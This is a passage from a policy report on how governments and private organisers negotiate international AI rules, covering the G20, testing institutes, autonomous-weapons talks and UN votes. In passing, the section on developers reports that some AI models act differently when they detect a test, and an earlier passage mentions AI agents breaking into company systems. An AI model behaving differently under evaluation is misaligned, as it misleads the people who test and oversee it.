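Britain will hold the G20 presidency in the same year. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of the presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and neither of the leaders' declarations came close to bringing that group together. Only six of the G20's 19 member countries are known to have signed one of those declarations: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye.

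Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would therefore have to satisfy governments that disagree about whether international AI rules should exist. G20 members, including the United States and China, have agreed on a general text before. In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, they endorsed AI principles taken from those the OECD had adopted a month earlier. The principles included transparency and robustness, but did not require developers to open their laboratories to outside testers. The compact is supposed to include independent checks on developers, which would be much harder to agree on.

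The G20's consensus rule is more a habit than a law. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the other leaders issued a declaration without it. Washington then said it would not invite South Africa to the G20 in 2026. So a determined chair can get around one member, though doing so does the group some harm. Britain could avoid the problem by using the method that worked at Bletchley Park, asking all members to sign a mild text and only some to sign a companion text on testing.

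### The network of AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test AI models. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name a year later. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain now coordinates it.

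The network is valuable to an organiser because of its membership. It includes the United States, Japan and South Korea, none of which signed the September Call or the Paris Call. Kenya is the only African member, and China does not belong.

Its institutes have tested models together from the start. In one exercise they ran the same safety tests in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. In another they tried ways to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The institutes wanted to learn how to make test results comparable across countries, not to rank the models. Governments will need comparable results before they can agree on any common limit, because a limit means little if two laboratories measure the same model and get different answers.

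Institutes can often cooperate when ministers can't, partly because engineers who disagree about a test can run it again. A joint exercise also doesn't need a declaration that a minister has to defend in parliament, and an institute that dislikes one exercise can skip it without stopping the others. The work fits the American position at the Security Council almost exactly, since it consists of national institutions sharing what they have learned.

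The institutes answer to the same governments that disagree at summits, and a minister can cut their budget or tell them to stop. The network can't make a developer hand over a model. Its members also can't commit their countries to anything beyond the technical work, so an organiser who reports that "the United States is taking part" should be clear that this means a testing institute and not the White House.

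Marenia could benefit from the network without being a full member, for example by sending two engineers to work at Singapore's institute for a few months. They would come home able to judge a technical proposal.

### How one state can hold up the weapons convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that limits particular weapons through separate binding protocols. It worked in 1995, when its members banned blinding lasers before armies had used them on any scale. But members decide by consensus, and they have been talking for 13 years about autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human control (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

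The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference that was supposed to decide the next steps. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

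Russia first objected to the European Union's right to speak, and without consensus on that, the conference could not adopt its agenda or its rules of procedure. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the delegates spent the entire week in informal talks as a result. They never reviewed the convention, as they had come to Geneva to do. An organiser who wants companies or charities to attend a consensus forum should settle their speaking rights months ahead, since any government can use a dispute over those rights to delay the meeting.

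The delegates then argued about wording. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some of them objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni. Rauf says Russia insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". In the end the parties gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A single party can hold them up on that too.

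Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The experts' old mandate, set by the parties in 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, their chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the agreed text includes a definition of the weapons. Three years of work have moved the assignment from the elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. Nakamitsu is right that this is progress, but at that pace the technology will develop well ahead of the text.

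One serious argument for consensus is that the main arms producers stay in the talks because nobody can outvote them, and a protocol they accepted would change far more than one they ignored. Russia and the United States are still part of the process after Geneva. But a government can also stay in the talks to prevent any progress, and the other delegations can't prove that this is its motive.

### What the votes in New York add

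Resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons pass easily in the UN General Assembly. At the first vote, in 2023, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions (CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*). A year later the full Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) calls a record. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The committee approved another such resolution in October 2026, with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

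Some of these are committee votes and some are votes of the whole Assembly, so small differences between the counts are not meaningful. About 165 countries voted in favour the first time, and support has stayed near that level. The votes have made the objectors look isolated but have not won them over. The resolution of December 2025 also asked the weapons convention's parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". More than 160 countries therefore sent the question back to the one forum where a single state could block it, presumably because that forum includes the countries that make the weapons.

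The voting records are still useful because they are public and show how nearly every country voted. In 2023, India, Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against the resolution, while China, Israel, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were among those that abstained. Türkiye and the Emirates still signed the September Call three years later, so a government that abstained on weapons may still be willing to discuss frontier AI.

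The seven countries that proposed negotiations in Geneva are also worth a closer look. Only one of them, Ireland, signed the September Call. Brazil, Mexico and Panama are the kind of government the Call lacked, and each already has diplomats who work on AI and are willing to put their country's name to a demanding proposal.

Two votes on the same day in November 2025 also allow a rare comparison between a general text and a specific one. A resolution on AI in the military domain passed in committee by 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions. Another, on the risks of using AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The nuclear resolution calls for human control of those systems, which concerns the few states that have such weapons and the allies that rely on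 them. Many of the 44 may therefore have been protecting an ally, but the resolution still received 51 fewer votes in favour. Because the committee and the technology were the same and no host had chosen the participants, this is better evidence than the summits provide that a text loses support when it names something that particular governments would have to do.

The United States was one of five countries that voted against the more general resolution in the full Assembly, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, the United Nations reported. The resolution's main practical step was to hold informal discussions in Geneva. Since the American government voted against even that, an organiser should not count on softer wording to win it over at the UN.

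A majority can take a blocked treaty out of a consensus forum. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. This worked because the text was finished and needed only approval. There is no finished text on autonomous weapons yet. Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the weapons convention if it stays blocked, but will probably wait to see what the next two years produce.

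### A declaration that nobody can block

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague, and any state can endorse it by informing the US government. A country that dislikes the text can stay out but can't weaken it. Neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

The declaration's endorsers say that their armed forces will review AI weapons for compliance with international law, train the people who use them, test the systems for well-defined purposes and be able to switch off one that behaves in unintended ways. None of this is binding, and each government decides for itself whether it has done enough. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries were invited to endorse in November 2023 left that out. Even an open declaration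 may therefore lose its most demanding commitment before other countries are invited to join.

The supporters have since met and set up working groups, one of which Bahrain and the United States led. Two years later Bahrain signed both declarations on frontier AI. There may be no connection, but an official who has run a working group on testing military AI will find a text on testing frontier models more familiar than most of her colleagues will.

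A declaration of this kind relies heavily on its lead state. The US administration that launched this one left office in January 2025, and its successor has voted against UN discussions of military AI and declined to endorse the text from A Coruña. A government that joined to please Washington now has less reason to take part.

### Universal forums or small ones?

The case for a universal forum is that it gives every country a voice and has legitimacy, meaning that people believe, with good reason, that it has the right to set terms for others. A model built in California may answer medical questions in Marenia or help somebody attack the country's power grid, so Marenians have a reasonable claim to be heard about it. Altman made much the same point when he said that decisions should belong to "governments accountable to the people they serve". A regulator in Nairobi or Brasília will also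 find it easier to adopt a standard that its own country's diplomats helped to write than one from a G7 communiqué.

However, equal votes don't bring equal influence. A large country can send a specialist to every session, while the diplomat who covers AI for Marenia probably also covers outer space and small arms. A universal forum also includes the governments that want to do the least.

Small forums are supposed to be faster and to go further, because fewer governments have to agree. This is true of the network of institutes. It's less true of the G7, where one reluctant member can hold back six others, and the weapons convention has 65 fewer members than the General Assembly and moves much more slowly on the same subject. The decision rule seems to matter more than the size. A small group gets further mainly when it can choose members who already agree, or let the ones who disagree sit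 out. (The Assembly's speed is also slightly misleading, since it is easy to pass a resolution that binds nobody.)

A small group also has to attract other countries later if its rules are to reach companies elsewhere. The OECD's principles spread to the G20 within weeks, but they required little of anyone. If a club of rich countries agreed on strict testing and then presented the finished text to Brazil, Brazil would probably object that it had not been consulted.

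It therefore makes sense to choose the forum for each request separately. Amodei's list at the Security Council is a good example. Common standards for testing belong with the institutes, where the American government already takes part and nobody has to sign anything. Reporting of serious incidents should probably start among a few governments that trust one another with confidential information, such as the signatories of the Paris Call, since a company will not want 193 delegations to read about a weakness it hasn't fixed. The United States and China have their own channel for the most dangerous cases.

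A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons needs nearly every country to join, because if a country stayed out, people could develop them there. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves, and almost all countries have joined it, but its members decide by consensus and have never agreed on a way to verify compliance. An organiser could first seek a UN General Assembly resolution, which would show which countries object, and leave the legal text for later.

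The September Call's idea of a new international institution also belongs in the General Assembly, because the Call is addressed to UN members. The Assembly could vote in a single autumn session to study the idea. The American government would almost certainly vote against doing so, as it did on the scientific panel. The organiser should try to get the 72 delegations that were absent from the panel vote to attend this one.

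## When will governments accept an invitation from a non-state organiser?

A charity, university, company or group of scientists can invite governments to a meeting or ask them to support a text it has written, but it can't table a UN resolution or add a paragraph to a G7 statement. Governments will often let an official attend such a meeting, but on AI they have rarely endorsed the result unless another government asked them to.

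### What makes an organiser legitimate?

A government that accepts an invitation lends some of its standing to the organiser, so its diplomats want to know what entitles the organiser to ask. That depends on whether the people affected, or their governments, helped set the terms, and on whether the organiser does useful work. People accept a parliament mainly for the first reason, because they elected it, and a weather service mainly for the second, because its forecasts are good.

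In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for international institutions that draws on both parts. Democratic states should give the institution their ongoing consent. It must respect basic human rights, bring benefits that no feasible alternative would bring, and do roughly what it claims. Outsiders also need enough information to check whether it meets these conditions, and some way to challenge its goals. Buchanan and Keohane did not require a world parliament, which they thought was unachievable.

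The standard was meant for bodies that make rules, so a charity can host a meeting without satisfying much of it, but needs to satisfy more before asking states to follow a text. Foreign ministries ask questions similar to the standard's criteria even when the charity is only hosting a meeting.

Suppose Marenia's foreign minister receives three letters in one week. A charity in Brussels asks her to sign a declaration, an AI company in California asks her to help design a testing scheme, and a university in Nairobi offers to host confidential talks on incident reporting.

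No state has consented to the charity's role, so she will ask what it offers that the UN's Global Dialogue doesn't. The answer may be a good one, such as speed or better experts. The company knows more about frontier models than anyone in her ministry, but it would be helping to design tests for its own products. She may also remember that six of the sixteen developers fell short of their Seoul promises. The university has no more authority than the charity, but it is asking for much less. She will probably send an official to Nairobi, ask Brussels who funds the charity, and forward the company's letter to the economy ministry.

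*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, found similar attitudes in a survey of experts. Of the actors in AI governance, the experts trusted companies least, largely because of their profit motive and lack of transparency, although companies hold essential knowledge. They trusted academics and civil society most, but thought they lacked the power to shape outcomes. People who answer surveys about informal diplomacy probably like academics and charities more than a finance minister does, so governments may rank both lower.

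### Orchestration, forwards and backwards

In 2015 Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl described how international organisations achieve things without the power to give orders, a method they called orchestration. A public body finds private groups that already share its goal and supports them with money, publicity or a place to meet. Those groups, which take part voluntarily, then influence companies or governments that the public body can't easily reach.

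An organiser who has the support of experts but not of states wants the reverse, with a private group working through a public body. The same logic suggests that this could work only if the government already wants the result and lacks something the organiser has, such as a draft text, technical staff or contacts inside the AI companies. The organiser must also let the government change the text and take the credit, as the campaign against landmines did with Canada. A prime minister is unlikely to put her name to a declaration if a charity insists on approving every change.

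Snidal also co-wrote Velasco and colleagues' memo on the AI summits. The memo recommends that the participating countries agree on an explicit mandate for the series and that the organisers keep in regular contact with the UN, partly to strengthen the series' legitimacy. If a summit that presidents attend needs this kind of support, a charity's meeting probably needs it more.

| Initiative | Who sent the invitation | Who took part | What governments did next |
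|---|---|---|---|
| Harnessing AI Risk summit | A volunteer-run initiative | One small state agreed; no leading laboratory did | Nothing known |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Three non-profit groups | Over 300 individuals and 90 organisations, but no government | No agreement on red lines by late November 2026 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists | Scientists from China and the West | No known commitments |
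| US–China Track 2 talks | Universities and think tanks | Experts from both countries | A shared position on AI and nuclear weapons, for which the talks may deserve no credit |
| International AI Safety Report | The governments at Bletchley Park | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries | Supported a second edition, without the United States |
| Singapore Consensus | The government of Singapore | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries | No commitments, and the text asked for none |

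### A summit without states

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative had to postpone a summit planned for 12 and 13 June in Geneva. Rufo Guerreschi, a volunteer and the initiative's only full-time worker, explained in its *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger* that it did so because only one small state had agreed to take part, although seven states and three of the five leading American AI laboratories had shown varying degrees of interest.

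The initiative won over only one of the seven states, but none of the three laboratories committed to anything either, so this isn't a case of willing developers and reluctant governments. The account doesn't name the states, and "interest" can mean anything from a meeting with a minister to a polite reply.

Guerreschi blamed the lack of money and paid staff and said the initiative needed a new strategy. Another likely cause was the size of the request. The initiative asked states to call a constituent assembly to create an international organisation that would ban unsafe AI systems and include an AI safety agency, an IT security agency and a public laboratory building the most capable safe AI. Marenia's foreign minister would have had to explain to her cabinet why Marenia should transfer powers to a body that did not exist, at the suggestion of a group with one full-time volunteer. The account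 also calls existing international efforts weak, undemocratic and largely co-opted by a few states and companies. That may be fair, but some of the officials he needed to persuade were working on those efforts.

His model was the Annapolis Convention of 1786, when, by his account, two American states convened three others and began the process that led to the US Constitution. Nine states ratified it, and later all thirteen did. But governments convened Annapolis, so to follow that precedent the initiative needed a founding state before it sent out invitations to a summit.

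Guerreschi also expected that once a few states had fully joined, others would follow easily. Free-riding makes that doubtful, since each new member makes it more comfortable to stay out. His proposed laboratory might have given states more reason to join if only members could use its systems, but it would have taken years to build, and the summit needed delegations by June.

### A campaign that governments heard but did not join

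The Global Call for AI Red Lines had far more support. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The organisers were CeSIA, The Future Society (a charity) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (a research centre at Berkeley). They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross and strong ways to enforce them.

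*Global Call for AI Red Lines* now lists more than 300 prominent supporters and over 90 organisations. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese developer Z.ai is on the same list as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models.

The supporters also include 11 former heads of state and ministers. Unlike a serving president, who usually has to consult her cabinet, a former one can sign freely. No government is on the list, but the campaign wasn't really collecting states' signatures, and its form only allows signing as an individual or an organisation. It asked governments to negotiate with one another but did not name one that should begin.

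The text also leaves open what the limits should be. The campaign gives examples, including autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but says that scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together. This vagueness probably helped bring Z.ai and PauseAI onto the same list. It can't be the main reason governments stayed away, because they often sign vague texts.

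Like the Red Lines call, the September Call was vague and came out as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, one day short of a year later. Twenty countries signed it at launch because a president and a prime minister had asked their counterparts to. The comparison isn't clean, since by then AI agents had broken into real companies' systems and people inside the AI industry had issued alarming warnings. The Red Lines campaign might have done better in 2026. But a private individual can't expect to reach the chancellor of Germany by phone, as the prime minister of Norway can.

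The first response from a major government was hostile: within days of the launch, Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. UN officials have been more receptive. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines and said that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). Two weeks later the September Call proposed convening states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. This is close to what the campaign wanted, though there is no evidence that the campaign prompted it.

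The campaign's deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. On 24 November, António Guterres asked countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if countries do as he asks, they could finish eleven months after the campaign's deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to follow up on his request.

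Governments can be slow to agree even on a limit that most of them support. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026, but the Geneva conference in November only extended the talks. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, admitted that "diplomats are very slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Red Lines campaign gave governments 15 months to agree on a whole set of limits.

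The campaign had better starting points. According to its page, the United States and China already agree that AI should not control the launch of nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO have accepted a prohibition on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. UNESCO's text is a non-binding recommendation, but Marenia has already approved it. An organiser could ask Marenia's ministers what they have done about it since, which is easier than asking them to sign something new.

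The people behind the call have had more success than the call itself. Ressa now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the call. According to Brookings, the panel warns in its first report that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear. The panel's members can't recommend red lines, but every government at the Global Dialogue in July heard from them.

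The Future Society also kept working with officials. According to its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), it ran an expert workshop on AI incidents with the OECD in November 2025, then addressed unacceptable risks at a meeting it held in London for more than 140 people from government, industry, charities and universities. Officials could accept the London invitation because attending did not commit their governments to anything.

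### Talks that need no reply from a government

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show through tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross these red lines. It also calls for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

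That last request is clear enough for a finance ministry to answer, but no government appears to have agreed to it. The scientists spoke only for themselves, so no ministry had to reply. The dialogues have probably had more influence through their participants. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan have all taken part. All five also signed the Red Lines call and were on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus in 2026.

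Because of this overlap, the experts already know one another when a government needs advice quickly, but their agreement also looks broader than it is. An official in Marenia who reads five statements on frontier AI may take them for five independent opinions when much the same people were behind all of them. An organiser should tell her about the overlap before she discovers it herself.

The Track 2 talks between American and Chinese experts are more private. ITU reports that the experts met in Thailand in 2024, among other places, and discussed military AI as well as safety. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Officials from the two countries had also met on AI in May, and nobody outside the governments can say which conversations influenced the agreement.

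Track 2 talks don't require governments to accept an invitation, only to let their experts travel. This is a weak form of consent, but it has some value, because a Chinese academic is unlikely to join sensitive talks with Americans if Beijing objects. However, governments can easily ignore the conclusions.

AI Safety Connect, the group that signed the Paris Call with governments and companies, instead holds events alongside official meetings and contributes to other organisers' projects. Its founders, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, contributed to the Singapore Consensus and to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report that researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led jointly. This small group has worked with organisers in France, Singapore and China within a few months, without first persuading any government to join an initiative of its own. But it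 has had to accept other organisers' agendas. France, for example, had the final say on the wording of the Paris Call.

### When a government sends the invitation

The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how to manage the risks. Scientists might have written a similar report without a commission, but governments would have had no particular reason to read it.

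Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and according to the report, the independent experts had full discretion over its content. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any particular policy. Marenia could therefore have nominated a professor without first settling its national position on AI.

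The countries, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists them, are:

- Europe: Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine.
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
- The Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.
- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.
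- The Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico.

The United States supported the first edition of the International AI Safety Report and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to back the final version. Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed this without giving a reason. The American government may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general, as it did from the World Health Organization that January. The report was still published because it did not need every government's approval.

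Nineteen of the 29 countries that nominated someone to the panel did not sign the September Call at its launch, among them China, India, Japan and all three Latin American countries. Each has at least one person who has followed the evidence closely and has contacts in government. An organiser who wants to recruit Brazil or Indonesia would do better to approach that person first than to write to a minister's general inbox. Norway and Finland led the September Call without nominating anyone to the panel, so a nomination is a poor guide to which governments will lead.

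A report commissioned by governments isn't guaranteed an audience either. At the Paris summit in February 2025, discussion of the first full edition of the report took place in a back room, according to RUSI, and presentations on security threats and company safety plans moved to hotels around the city. The governments that had commissioned the report were there, but France, as host, controlled the main stage.

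Singapore used a similar method on a smaller scale. Its government invited scientists to agree on research priorities for AI safety in April 2025, and again in May 2026. The second meeting produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which covers topics such as how to test models that can tell they are being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, including that people should be able to interrupt them and trace their actions. Contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. Officials from India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU also took part.

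Few private organisers could have got that many competitors and governments to work on one document. Singapore's invitation was also easy to accept because the text is presented as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. It argues that countries and companies can share safety research without losing much competitive advantage. An American company and a Chinese one could therefore agree on what to study even if they disagreed about who should regulate them.

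The secretariat had four people from Singapore's digital regulator, two from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, and one from the Future of Life Institute, a charity best known for its campaigns in the West. This is orchestration in the usual direction, with a government working through non-state organisations, but it also shows how an organiser can offer help. Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute supplied staff and contacts, and the invitation went out in the name of Singapore's government, which both Washington and Beijing talk to.

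### Do the developers weaken the invitation?

A frontier developer's support can make a meeting look important, but it can also make a government suspect capture, where an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. A developer on a drafting committee could favour a test that its own models already pass, or one too expensive for smaller competitors. This could happen even if the developer were sincerely recommending the methods it knows best.

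Several governments have expressed this suspicion in public. At the General Assembly in September, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of promoting a race without ethical limits while bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Macron said that countries should be able to audit models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He was still willing to talk with them, since seven weeks later he invited some of those actors to sign the Paris Call. Ed Miliband told the Security Council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

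Companies raise the objection against one another too. In July the French developer Mistral said it was risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral releases models that others can download and adapt, and it was defending them against a report it thought penalised open-source work. It has an obvious commercial interest here, as does a rival that wants tighter rules on downloadable models.

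Financial ties can create the same suspicion even when no company takes part. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was also an early investor in Anthropic and DeepMind. The institute has criticised both companies and campaigns for rules that would restrain them, but a minister who first learns of his investments from a journalist may still wonder what else the organiser has not disclosed.

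The other common complaint is that the organisers are mostly Western. Groups from Bangladesh, Gambia, Nepal and Nigeria signed the Red Lines call, but the three organisations that ran it were from Europe and the United States. To a diplomat from the Global South, this can look like an invitation to support a text that others have already finished. An organiser based elsewhere won't please everyone either. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing and has close ties to the Chinese government. Its November report had contributors from Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Ant. American officials would have questions about those contributors, much as Chinese officials do about contributors from California.

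The reason to include developers is that only they can show their unreleased models and internal records. Some models now act differently when they detect a test, and developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems internally. An outsider who sees only the finished product may miss both problems. A meeting on testing without developers could easily recommend a test that no longer works.

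This justifies asking companies for evidence and access, but not letting them decide the rules. A drug company knows more about its new medicine than the regulator does, but the regulator still decides whether to approve it. Ebner and colleagues recommend inviting the people who build the models rather than the companies' policy staff. That would probably improve the technical discussion, although an engineer with shares in the company also has a financial interest.

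The easiest safeguard an organiser can offer governments is to disclose its funding in the invitation, including the donors, the amounts and any large investments the donors have in AI companies. Some donors will object, and the organiser may have to do without their money.

Co-organisers from several regions take longer to arrange. They need to join before drafting starts and have real control over the agenda and part of the guest list. A university in Nairobi that receives the final text a week before the launch, for example, would contribute only its logo. The division of work in Singapore is a better model because people from Beijing helped run the process from inside the secretariat.

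The companies should also have no vote on the text. They could submit written comments, which would be published, and governments would then decide what to change. Observer status, which Velasco and colleagues suggest as a fallback, would be one way to arrange this. The AI Safety Report already protects its independent experts from governments in roughly this way, since the advisers comment and the experts decide.

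Companies may be less willing to support a text they couldn't vote on. They could still sign a separate list of commitments, as they did in Seoul, where each promise was clearly the company's own. A separate list would also let Marenia's foreign minister tell her parliament that governments wrote the part her country signed.

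## What can be offered to a country that hesitates?

Some governments trust the organiser, send capable officials and agree with most of the text, but still don't sign. An offer can change their minds if it addresses their reason for holding back. For example, free computing power does little to reassure a finance minister who fears losing a data centre, and a country with nobody who can interpret a test report gains little from a promise of light regulation.

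### What is holding the country back?

Most hesitant governments have at least one of five reasons.

| Reason | What may help | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing investment | Duties that start only when competing countries accept them too; freedom to choose domestic rules | The governments drafting the text |
| Little capacity | Training, computing power, evaluation methods, money for delegations | Testing institutes, richer governments, charities, developers |
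| No voice in the drafting | A place in the core group before a draft exists | The lead state |
| Dependence on a larger ally | Signatures from the ally's other friends; AI from more than one supplier | Governments close to the same ally; developers in several countries |
| Doubt about the risk | Test results, incident reports, and tests for harms the country already worries about | Researchers, testing institutes, developers |

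Governments often say only that they need more time, which could mean any of the five reasons for hesitating. In Marenia, the economy ministry fears losing a foreign data centre, the digital ministry is short of engineers, and the foreign minister doesn't want to annoy Washington. The organiser should ask each of them what would have to change for Marenia to sign, starting with whichever ministry could block the text on its own.

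Dependence on an ally may be less of an obstacle than it looks. A nervous foreign minister may find a list of the American partners that signed the September Call more persuasive than any argument about risk. At least eight of the signatories, including Finland and Norway, already belonged to Pax Silica, an American-led technology group, according to the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). They signed even though the American government rejects global control of AI. Three of them (Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) then signed the group's next declaration in November, so they don't seem to have lost their place by signing the Call.

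A country that seems to doubt the risk may instead rank other risks higher. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which sorts the dangers into four groups: environmental harm, bias and other problems within systems, unemployment and other structural problems, and threats to African values. Loss of control isn't one of the four. The strategy does cover misinformation, so help with testing for misinformation would be a better first offer.

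### Which benefits can members keep to themselves?

If outsiders get a benefit too, a hesitant country can simply wait.

| Offer | Can members keep it to themselves? | Can a developer supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of serious incidents | The technical details, for a while | Only for its own models |
| Evaluation methods and results | Only the unpublished ones | Only its own |
| Access to tested advanced models | Yes | Only while its home government allows it |
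| Computing power and training | Yes, though trained people may leave | Yes, within export rules |
| A seat in the drafting | Yes, until the text is finished | No |
| Money for delegations | Yes, but countries need it before they join | Yes, but governments may suspect the motive |
| Freedom to choose domestic rules | Outsiders already have it | No |

Early warning could appeal to ministries with no interest in AI policy, because it helps them protect banks and power stations. Even the two largest AI powers lack a dependable system for it. VOA (2026) reported in mid-November that the United States and China had discussed an emergency mechanism in September but had not yet put it into operation, so they still relied on direct contact between senior officials. Marenia's officials have no such contacts.

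A group of countries shouldn't hide a cyberattack from outsiders, since an attacker who gets into an outsider's network may move on to a member's. The group could warn every country of an attack under way, but give members the technical details first and send them engineers to help with repairs.

Countries outside the group can use nearly all of its evaluation methods, and they should be able to, because comparable results depend on shared methods. The group could instead offer members a service. For example, its institutes could test a medical chatbot in Marenia's language before Marenia's hospitals buy it, and give the results to the ministry in confidence.

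Marenia needs money to send delegates to the meetings where it will decide whether to join, so that money can't be a reward for joining. A charity or a richer government should offer it to every country that needs it, whatever position the delegates take. Delegations cost much less than complying with a treaty, which the Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries pay for.

An agreement can promise a hesitant country that joining will take away as little as possible of its freedom to choose domestic rules. This isn't really a benefit of joining, since a country that stays out keeps all of that freedom. The text might require independent testing before release and let each government decide whether to impose it through a new law, a licence or a condition in public contracts. The Council of Europe's AI convention does something similar by having each party declare how it will address risks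 from private companies. Governments may choose whichever method is weakest, so the text should at least make them publish what they chose and how it is working.

### What happened when Washington cut off access?

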